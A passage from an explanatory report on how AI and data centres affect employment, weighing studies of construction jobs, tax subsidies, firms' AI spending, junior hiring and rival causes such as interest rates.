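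In the statistical studies, construction employment rises early, but the increase then fades. In Alvarez and colleagues' May version, the estimate for construction fell from 0.600 over the first ten years to 0.071 over twenty-five. Hicks and colleagues also found only a short-term increase in Texas. The disagreement is about how many builders would otherwise have been working on something else.

Hicks's earlier estimates give a reason to suspect that many would have been. Each new data centre added about 195 jobs in non-residential building, the part of the industry most likely to build it, but Hicks found no detectable increase across construction as a whole. Crews can move from building houses to building data centres, so a gain in one part of the industry can be a loss in another. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce*, a guide for local officials from a labour-market data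 firm, also lists the risk that data centres will pull scarce workers away from other local priorities.

Juriga and Ray (2026), in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition*, report that US spending on data-centre construction rose by more than 32 per cent in 2025, while construction spending overall fell by more than 1 per cent. When other construction is falling, some of the people building a data centre would otherwise have been out of work. But high interest rates and high prices for labour and materials hold back other building, and data centres may be adding to those prices.

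The number of jobs added probably differs by trade. Alvarez and colleagues cite an industry estimate that electrical and mechanical systems account for 53 per cent of the cost of building a data centre. A slump in house-building frees carpenters and roofers, who can't easily do electrical or mechanical work, while hospitals and factories compete with data centres for electricians.

Only half of US metropolitan areas gained construction jobs over the year, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026), published in October. The association, which represents contractors, attributes the gains to demand from data centres, power projects and factories. Houston and Baton Rouge had the largest gains, and Atlanta and Anchorage had the largest losses. Atlanta lost jobs even though Georgia, where it is the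 largest city, is one of the states that have competed hardest for data centres with tax breaks. This does not show that data centres crowded out other work, because office and housing construction may have declined for other reasons.

Even a clear local gain in jobs may not be a national gain. Suppose a project employs 1,000 builders for a year, of whom 300 had been out of work, 300 came from other states and 400 left other sites in the county.

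| Area | Job-years gained | Job-years lost elsewhere in the area | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Country | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

*An invented example that assumes nobody replaces the builders who left.*

If the other sites wait for workers and finish a year late, their job-years are only postponed. The country then gains a net 300 job-years in the first year and possibly 1,000 in total, provided the delayed work employs builders who would otherwise have been idle. If developers cancel the other projects, the gain stays at 300.

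### Would the project have come without a subsidy?

At least 35 US states offer tax breaks specifically for data centres, and packages for a single facility routinely exceed $100 million, according to Bahar and Wright's May paper. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, Brookings reports. Hicks and colleagues cite a projection that Texas's incentives will cost $9 billion by 2030 and call them an inefficient way to create local jobs.

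A subsidy adds jobs only if it changes the developer's decision, so the cost of each additional job is:

cost per job = subsidy ÷ (jobs the project adds × share of such projects that would not have come otherwise)

If a state gives $100 million to a project that adds 200 jobs, and no such project would come without the money, each job costs $500,000. If four out of five such projects would have come anyway, each job created by the money costs $2.5 million. Spread over twenty years, that is $25,000 per job-year in the first case and $125,000 in the second.

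Nobody directly observes what share of data centres would have been built without incentives, but the size of the incentives is a clue. Brookings reports that they equal about 2 per cent of construction investment in hyperscale counties, where power, land and fibre determine the location. In the Site Selection excerpt, Bahar and Wright say these projects would largely have happened anyway. In colocation counties, incentives equal about 62 per cent of investment, so they may well affect where companies build, but Bahar and Wright find that those data centres bring smaller local benefits.

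A saving of 2 per cent could still decide a company's choice between two equally good sites on either side of a state border. The subsidy would then add jobs in the winning state, but nationally it would only have moved them a few miles at public expense.

Tax breaks can also take away a host community's main benefit from a data centre. Darrell West of Brookings told Skinner that the largest local benefit is tax revenue, not employment, as long as the community hasn't waived the taxes. A county that collects $10 million a year from a data centre could employ 100 teachers at $100,000 each, including benefits. Virginia's typical data centre employs half as many people.

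Yue and Zeng report that in 2026 Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium on new data centres but signed a law that bars them from state tax incentives. Researchers may be able to test the effect of these incentives by comparing the projects that developers announce in Maine with those in similar states that still offer tax breaks.

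## Do companies that spend more on AI employ more people?

Most companies that pay for AI are ordinary businesses that buy chatbots, coding tools and similar services. Together they employ far more people than the AI industry, so even a small average effect on their staff numbers could add or remove more jobs than exist at all AI labs and data centres.

Researchers have usually had to infer which businesses use AI from their job advertisements or the kinds of workers they employ. A study based on companies' payments for AI found that the heaviest buyers grew faster than similar firms. Studies that measure AI use in other ways have found less hiring, especially of junior staff.

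### A study of what firms pay for AI

Ramp provides company cards and bill payment, so its records show what its customers pay AI suppliers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links these records to Revelio Labs' employment histories for 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

A firm becomes an adopter in the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. The $100 is for the whole firm, not for each employee. Kharazian and colleagues then rank adopters by how much they spend per head:

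intensity = AI spending in the first three months ÷ (3 × staff in the month before adoption)

| | Never adopted | Lower two-thirds of spenders | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median growth in staff over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |

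Firms that bought AI were already growing faster beforehand than firms that never did, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate AI's effect. Kharazian and colleagues instead compare early adopters with later ones. If one firm starts paying for AI in January 2024 and a similar firm starts in January 2025, the second serves as the comparison during 2024. The study combines many such comparisons, always between firms that end up in the same spending group, and adjusts for sector. Like other difference-in-differences studies, it assumes that employment in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI.

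Over the two years after adopting AI, the top third of spenders had on average 10.2 per cent more staff than the comparison firms (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5.5 to 15 per cent). Entry-level employment was 12 per cent higher, and the number of engineers, salespeople and customer-service staff also rose. The other spenders had 0.6 per cent fewer staff than their comparison firms, a difference that was not statistically significant.

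### What the 10 per cent covers

The 10.2 per cent figure is an average gap, not a typical firm's growth over two years. The gap was about 2 per cent three months after adoption, 7 per cent after six months, 21 per cent after a year and 32 per cent after eighteen months. It was 57 per cent by the end of the second year, but this estimate is imprecise because few firms had used AI for that long.

The result also covers few workers, because the heaviest spenders per head are mostly small firms. At the average sizes in the table, the top third employed about 44,000 people in total and the other adopters about 768,000. A gain of 10.2 per cent in the first group is about 4,500 jobs, which would be offset by a loss of 0.6 per cent in the second, or about 4,600 jobs. The estimate for the second group is too uncertain to show that AI cut jobs, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from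 a fall of 3.7 per cent to a rise of 2.6 per cent. But a 10 per cent gain at the heaviest spenders is still weak evidence about adopters as a whole.

Summaries of the study often omit this distinction. *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, at one point describes the finding as 10 per cent employment growth "among firms adopting AI". It also notes that Ramp's customers are not a representative sample and lean towards technology. In the Census Bureau's more representative survey, only 5 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

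### Can $400 a year per employee explain the growth?

Spending $33.67 a month per employee comes to about $404 a year. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) doubt that such low spending caused so much growth, even though the study that reported the growth compares adopters only with later adopters.

A rough calculation supports their doubt. A firm with the top group's average of 27 employees would spend about $11,000 a year on AI. A 10.2 per cent gain in employment is 2.7 extra people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary of $126,000, or about 30 times the AI spending.

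This doesn't rule out a causal effect, because a cheap tool can be worth far more than it costs. If AI freed four hours of every employee's week and the firm turned all of that time into extra sales, the gain might pay for a 10 per cent larger workforce. On the same assumptions, a 57 per cent larger workforce would require AI to free more than twenty hours a week. Even four hours is a lot to expect from early use of AI. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that US executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 2.25 per cent over three years, which is equivalent to less than an hour a week.

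Another possibility is that growing firms buy more software. Suppose a startup raises $10 million in January, subscribes to AI coding tools in February and hires 15 engineers over the next eighteen months. Before February, its staff numbers could look just like a later adopter's. A gap between the two would then open gradually, as it does in the study, even if the AI tools had no effect on hiring.

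Funding is a particular concern because 34 per cent of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5 per cent of firms that never adopted AI. Kharazian writes in Ramp's letter presenting the results, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, that a firm's funders predict its use of AI better than its sector does. The main estimate nevertheless adjusts for sector but not funding.

The spending measure also partly reflects firm size. A firm with five employees has to spend at least $20 per employee each month to reach the $100 threshold, while a firm with 193 can reach it with 52 cents per employee. Small firms that survive often grow quickly in percentage terms, with or without AI. The estimates leave out any month in which a firm has fewer than five staff or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp, so firms that collapse disappear from the data.

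### The case for a causal effect

Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that adopters differ from other firms, but give several reasons to think AI contributed to the growth. Before adoption, staff numbers at adopters as a whole closely followed those at later adopters. The gains appeared only among heavy spenders, and Kharazian argues in the letter that spending per head identifies the firms using the most advanced products, such as coding agents. Spending also rises after the first three months, so $33.67 understates what these firms eventually pay. Kharazian attributes the delay before the gains to a learning curve, and suggests that AI lets a small firm take on work it previously couldn't afford.

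The evidence on earlier trends is weaker for the heavy spenders than for adopters as a whole. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, their staff numbers already differed significantly from those of the comparison firms. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty shows a significant difference when none exists, so one such month in 11 would be unremarkable, but three are a warning. In the information sector, which includes software and media, none of the 11 months showed a significant difference, and heavy spenders had 13.4 per cent more staff afterwards. That is probably the study's best evidence, but this was the only sector with a statistically significant gain, and the new-funding explanation applies to software startups as much as to any other firm.

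Both companies behind the study have a commercial interest in the subject. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, which handles customers' purchases of AI, and the third works at Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. In its letter, Ramp advises business owners who have tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it". The researchers do publish the failed checks and the null result for most adopters, which makes the study easier to judge.

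Another vendor, the payroll company Gusto, found a similar gap. Small businesses using AI added about 7 per cent more staff than non-users in their first year, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). Gusto's payroll records are more reliable than online profiles, but Kharazian and colleagues reject this kind of comparison with non-users for their main estimate because adopters were already growing faster.

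Staff numbers also exclude freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's data to study firms that relied on online freelancers before ChatGPT. As these firms adopted AI, they spent less on freelancers, and for each dollar they cut, they spent only about three cents more on AI. A firm could therefore add employees while paying for less work overall. The result also suggests that small sums spent on AI can accompany much larger changes in labour spending.

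### Fewer junior staff at adopting firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that firms that adopted generative AI hired fewer junior workers. They also used Revelio Labs' data, covering more than 280,000 US firms, but counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7 per cent of the firms but 16 per cent of employment, so they were about four times the average size.

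Junior employment followed similar paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9 per cent relative to the others over six quarters. The decline came mainly from slower hiring, since junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to.

In a second test, Hosseini and Lichtinger measured the difference between junior and senior employment within each firm, then compared it between AI adopters and other firms. Anything that changes a whole firm's growth, such as new funding, affects junior and senior staff alike and cancels out. This deals with the main weakness of the Ramp study, and the estimated fall in junior employment was still about 9 per cent. But the test also cancels out any effect of AI on the firm's total size. If 40 of a firm's 100 workers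 are junior, a 9 per cent fall removes 3.6 jobs, and the firm would need 6 per cent more senior staff to make up for them.

The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to take over, though they can't test this directly. If those firms overestimated what AI would soon do, the fall could be temporary. They also checked whether interest rates explained the fall, and found that junior employment responded no differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy at adopters than at other firms.

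Firm size may partly explain why these results differ from Ramp's. In the Ramp study, the entry-level share of the workforce fell by 0.5 percentage points among the lower spenders, which had 193 staff on average, and rose by 1.1 points among the small, heavy spenders. AI may therefore be reducing junior hiring at large employers while small, fast-growing firms hire more juniors, but the two studies define adoption so differently that this is only a possibility.

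### Job advertisements and AI agents

More recent evidence covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied 1,784 US companies listed on the stock market. They didn't observe what each company spent on AI. Instead, they estimated its exposure from its share price:

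weekly return = *a* + *b* × growth in agent use + *c* × return on the whole market + remainder

Agent use is the volume of text that agents process through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to hundreds of AI models. The number *b* is the company's exposure, which is high if its shares tend to do well in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Borri and colleagues found that companies with higher exposure were later more likely to mention AI agents in official filings, which suggests the measure captures something real. However, share prices reflect what investors expect, and a company can be exposed without buying much AI.

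Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.1 per cent lower growth in job postings over the next six months. The gap was 4.7 per cent in the six months after September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent. It was concentrated in jobs below senior level, with no statistically significant effect on senior jobs. Lower growth in postings doesn't necessarily mean fewer employees, especially if fewer people are leaving.

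Borri and colleagues also measured companies' exposure to AI use in general. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had about 9 per cent higher growth in capital expenditure, but no statistically significant difference in job postings after adjusting for exposure to agents.

### Tasks lost and firms that grow

A company can need fewer people for the tasks AI takes over and still grow. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that AI reduced demand for workers in occupations where it could do more of the tasks. The loss was smaller when AI affected only a few of an occupation's tasks, because workers could spend more time on the rest. For example, if AI can write an analyst's summaries but do none of their other work, the analyst can do more interviews. AI also made the firms that adopted it more productive, and their growth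 raised demand for labour enough to offset most of the losses, so the overall effects on employment were modest.

Hampole and colleagues used firms' historical recruiting links with universities as an instrumental variable to separate cause from selection. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly describe earlier kinds of AI. The balance between lost tasks and growth could be different for generative AI.

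Large companies show no single pattern. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score 510 of the largest listed US companies from 1 to 5 on their use of AI, as described in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. The table shows how much staff numbers at each level tended to differ from those at level 1, after adjusting for permanent differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

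| Level of AI adoption | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2: exploring | +8% | −6% |
| 3: using AI in specific products or processes | +11% | −2% |
| 4: using AI in production | +28% | −6% |
| 5: AI central to the business | +44% | +22% |

*Converted from the logarithmic estimates of Yu and colleagues.*

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that being large leads companies to adopt AI, because large companies have more data and can spread the fixed costs of AI over more sales. Level 5 also includes companies that sell AI or the equipment for it, such as Meta and Broadcom, so some of their hiring may result from other firms' AI spending. The estimate for the other level 5 companies is based on very few firms. The data end before Amazon, a level 5 company, cut about 16,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026.

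The researchers found no clear link between the level of AI adoption and capital expenditure. Most companies rent AI from suppliers and record it as a running cost, so capital expenditure is a poor measure of how much a typical company spends on AI.

### Customers taken from competitors

Even if AI leads the firms that buy it to employ more people, total employment in their industry may not rise. Suppose firms A and B each have 100 workers, and each worker serves 10 customers. Firm A buys AI, which lets each of its workers serve 12. It cuts its prices and gains 320 customers, so it now needs 110 workers to serve 1,320 customers. The effect on total employment depends on where the new customers came from.

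| Source of A's 320 new customers | A's staff | B's staff | Total | A's growth minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from B | 110 | 68 | 178 | 42 points |
| 100 from B, 220 new to the industry | 110 | 90 | 200 | 20 points |
| All new to the industry | 110 | 100 | 210 | 10 points |

*An invented example.*

Firm A grows by 10 per cent in every row, while industry employment falls by 22 jobs, stays the same or rises by 10. A study that uses B as the comparison firm would double-count the business that moved, and so report the largest gain, 42 percentage points, when the industry loses the most jobs.

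A's advantage may not last either. If B buys the same software and wins its customers back, each firm again serves 1,000 customers but needs only about 83 workers. The industry returns to 200 workers only if lower prices bring in 20 per cent more customers than it started with.

The firms in the Ramp study probably don't compete directly with many of the later adopters, so this kind of double counting may be small. The larger problem is that the study doesn't measure job losses at rivals outside the comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger similarly warn that their results show how adopters changed relative to other firms, not how employment changed across the economy.

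The gains in the Ramp study were clearest in the information sector, where a software company can win customers from rivals anywhere in the country. Yet US employment in publishing, which includes software, fell in the year to October 2026. This pattern could arise if heavy users of AI were taking business from their competitors, or if high interest rates or earlier over-hiring were shrinking the industry while its strongest firms, which also happened to buy the most AI, kept growing.

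## How can AI's effect on employment be separated from other causes?

US employers began to advertise fewer office jobs in 2022, and generative AI is one of at least five possible reasons. The others are over-hiring during the pandemic, higher interest rates, a tax rule that made software development more expensive, and the movement of jobs abroad. All five could reduce hiring in many of the same occupations, so researchers look for comparisons in which AI's effect would differ from the others.

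### The rival causes and their dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 to early 2022 | Technology firms and other office employers hire heavily |
| January 2022 | US companies lose the right to deduct software development costs in the year they pay them |
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts to raise interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Job postings peak in the occupations most exposed to AI |
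| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March and August 2023 | OpenAI lets other companies build on ChatGPT's technology, then sells a version for large companies |
| Summer 2023 | The Federal Reserve stops raising rates |
| July 2025 | Congress restores the immediate deduction for software work done in the United States |

A company that hired ahead of demand in 2021 needs fewer recruits for several years, even if nothing else changes. Interest rates rose by more than 5 percentage points in about sixteen months, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing for expansion more expensive and make investors less patient with companies that don't expect profits for years.

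The tax rule, known as Section 174, mattered most to small software companies. Suppose a company has $1 million in sales and spends it all on developers. Before 2022 it had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only a tenth of the developers' cost in the first year and had to spread the rest over the next five. It therefore owed 21 per cent corporate tax on $900,000, or $189,000, despite having made no money. Companies had to spread the cost of developers abroad over fifteen years, so the rule gave them no reason to move the work overseas.

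The effect of hiring abroad is hard to separate from AI's because hiring abroad has no clear starting date. Remote work during the pandemic taught employers that people could do many office jobs from anywhere, including countries with lower wages. If an employer moves junior jobs overseas and gives its remaining staff AI tools in the same year, even the employer may not know which change let it do without new graduates at home.

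### Why a chart of software postings can't choose

Job postings for software developers began to collapse before ChatGPT's release, which a popular chart of the decline marks with a vertical line. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) uses more than 238 million US job postings to show that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, so AI cannot have started the decline.

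ChatGPT could still have prolonged the decline in postings. Suppose that an index of postings falls from 100 in spring 2022 to 70 when ChatGPT comes out, and to 50 a year later. ChatGPT can't have caused the first 30 points of the decline. During the following year, however, the Federal Reserve was still raising rates for many months, companies that had over-hired were still shrinking, and the first tax bills under the new rule came due in spring 2023. The index is equally consistent with any division of the last 20 points among AI and these other causes.

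Employment reacts later than job postings, because a company that stops advertising jobs keeps its existing staff and shrinks only as they leave. A fall in employment that began just after November 2022 could therefore be the delayed result of a hiring freeze that started that spring.

### Three comparisons that narrow the list

Researchers compare groups that AI should affect differently. They usually sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

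| Comparison | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed and less exposed occupations | Anything that changes hiring equally everywhere, such as a general slowdown | Over-hiring, interest rates, the tax rule and hiring abroad, if they hit exposed occupations harder |
| Occupations within the same firm at the same date | Interest rates, over-hiring or a funding shortage, if they affect the whole firm equally | Causes that affect particular jobs inside the firm, such as the tax rule on developers or the transfer of support desks abroad |
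| Younger and older workers in the same occupations | Anything that affects an occupation at every age, such as weaker demand for software | Causes that affect new entrants most, such as hiring freezes, disrupted schooling and remote work |

The second comparison is between occupations within the same firm. For example, a software firm might cut a tenth of its staff in every occupation because its investors want savings, then cut its coders by a further 5 per cent because AI writes some of the code. Comparing coders with the firm's other staff removes the first cut and keeps the second. Like Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of junior and senior staff, it also removes any extra hiring that AI made possible across the whole firm.

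### Young workers in US payroll records

The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses all three comparisons. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from the payroll provider ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 per cent of its starting level instead of 110). The shortfall was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

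Almost all of the gap came from slower hiring. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave more often than those in other jobs. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

They then controlled for the other possible causes, using a slightly different measure, the employment growth of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

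| Adjusting for | Gap for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% |
| Occupations' sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0% (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. If pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, exposed occupations would have suffered most, because they employ most of the graduates, and the smaller, adjusted estimate would be better. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the estimates give a range from about 8 to 18 per cent.

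The results hold when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, which suggests that the tax rule and over-hiring in technology don't fully explain them. The gap also kept widening for a year after Congress restored the deduction, although companies may take longer than that to change their hiring. Hiring abroad cannot fully explain the results either, because young bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists fared worse than other young workers whose jobs are also hard to do remotely.

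The finding hardest to explain without AI is that the fall in young workers' employment is associated with one way of using it and not another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish handing a task over to the model from working on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks in an occupation, but working with the model had no such association. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference, although routine work that is easy to hand to a machine may also be the first that employers cut in any slowdown.

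### The case for interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at the AI company Google, think Federal Reserve policy explains the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers better than AI does. Almost half of the early decline had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused that drop, companies would have had to redesign their work around a consumer chatbot within about six months. In a Census Bureau survey in late 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

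They also argue that exposed jobs are concentrated in industries that depend on low interest rates. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Postings for exposed jobs also fell further than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

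In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reach the opposite view of which jobs are sensitive to interest rates. They use estimates by Gregor Zens and co-authors, which suggest that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive, because building and similar work reacts most to borrowing costs. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research for its finding that monetary policy disproportionately affects workers with easily automated tasks. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity barely changes the result, from 17.9 to 17.8 per cent, but the estimates come from interest-rate changes before 2020 and do not separate young workers from old, so the adjustment may miss what happened to junior staff at software companies after 2022.

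When the Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firm at the same date, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. A decline that began in 2024 is easier to attribute to AI, because by then companies had versions of it they could use with confidential data. However, in the researchers' August update, the within-firm estimates depend on which firms they include, and they changed more than the other estimates when the researchers improved their data.

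### When workers grow out of the age group

The age comparison also has a weakness. Older age groups are refilled as younger workers age into them, but the youngest group can be refilled only by hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at each age from 22 to 65 that stops hiring for a year and lays nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26, no new 22-year-olds arrive, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while the other age groups stay the same size. The comparison would make it look as if young workers had been singled out, even though the freeze applied to all ages.

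This effect can also make a single shock look like a worsening trend. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 each year, so it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. In 2022 hiring drops to 90 a year and stays there.

| Years after the drop | Workers aged 22–25 | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | −2.5% |
| 2 | 380 | −5% |
| 3 | 370 | −7.5% |
| 4 | 360 | −10% |
| 5 | 360 | −10% |

*An invented example in which nobody leaves before the age of 26.*

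In the table, the gap grows for four years although hiring falls only once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the widening of the gap through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked, as evidence against a temporary shock. The table suggests that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fall in hiring in 2022 could still be widening the gap. Hiring would have to have stayed low, though, and higher rates alone should have stopped holding it back as they came down. If the gap is still growing in 2027 and 2028, a fall in 2022 will no longer explain it.

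Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether ageing explains their result by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at people aged 18 to 21. In both groups, exposed and unexposed jobs depend on new entrants to a similar extent, and both groups show a similar divergence. Iscenko and Curto Millet offer contrary evidence that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. However, employers might be filling fewer of the junior vacancies they advertise, which postings can't show.

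### Does the pattern hold outside ADP?

Employment in AI-exposed occupations was already on a different path before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those 30 points to the end of the pandemic boom. The other 17 points are a fall below the 2018–2019 level, so if that level was normal, over-hiring explains less than half of the fall.

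The ADP sample also differs from US employers in general, as it has many large firms, few with under 10 employees, and only firms that survived throughout. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 is 2.2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 per cent in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 per cent, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. A 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey accounts for some of the difference.

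The 19 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the national shortfall among young workers, though the evidence for a decline in white-collar industries is stronger. Young people whom large firms turn away may also find work at small firms that ADP doesn't serve.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

All of these comparisons are based on what AI could do in a job, not on whether workers used it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about their use of AI chatbots for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after November 2022.

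Chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change relative to non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not change their total hours by more than 2 per cent either. Users earned about 4 to 9 per cent more than non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed, so the gap reflects the selection effect.

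Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use. The researchers could rule out a drop larger than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged AI use, so their adoption could account for at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total fall of about 0.6 points, and most of the fall must have other causes.

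A cause that affects adopters and non-adopters alike could still involve AI. If every firm stopped recruiting juniors because it expected AI to replace them, comparing the two groups would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility. The comparison is also less clear-cut because about 40 per cent of workers at workplaces with no AI initiatives had used chatbots at work. The records end in December 2024, before most companies had AI agents that could finish whole tasks. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect in their first two years, but much weaker evidence about 2026.

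Hosseini and Lichtinger did find fewer junior staff at US firms that adopted AI, but they counted a firm as an adopter only if it had advertised for people to build AI into its work. That is a much deeper commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot.

### Tracking the whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, originally tracked how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk, but it had not. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

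The Budget Lab's results mainly rule out large effects, so they don't contradict the ADP study. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A gap of 21 points for the young workers in those occupations amounts to at most about 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years, which a measure of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Budget Lab also relies on a household survey, which makes small groups hard to follow.

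Two September 2026 studies of new graduates seem to disagree. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that graduates' unemployment did not jump in June, July and August 2026. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The study found some sign that graduates in jobs suited to remote work did worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent.

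Unemployment figures don't count a graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop, but earnings figures can reflect the change. The Census Bureau paper attributes part of the drop in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons also cover all graduates, including nurses and teachers, while the Census Bureau paper singles out the subjects where AI should matter most. Still, new graduates did not face a surge in unemployment.

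### What managers expect

Researchers at the Atlanta Fed and partner institutions asked finance chiefs directly about AI's effect on employment, rather than inferring it from employment data. The Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace* (2026) reports on 603 responses from a regular panel of executives, collected between 11 November and 16 December 2025. The executives described little AI-driven decline in employment so far and expected little in the near term, but they did expect a shift from routine clerical work towards skilled technical work. HR Dive puts the expected fall in routine clerical roles at 2 percentage points by 2028.

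Managers can tell a post they cut to save money from one that software took over, so surveying them should rule out other causes. But a manager only knows about one company. The manager of a translation agency that loses customers to chatbots may attribute job cuts to weak sales, and an executive whose firm wins business by using AI won't count the jobs lost at its competitors.

The average also does not show how expectations differed by company size. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller firms expected modest increases. If a company with 50,000 staff cuts 1 per cent of them, 100 small firms would each have to hire five people to make up the loss.

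### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

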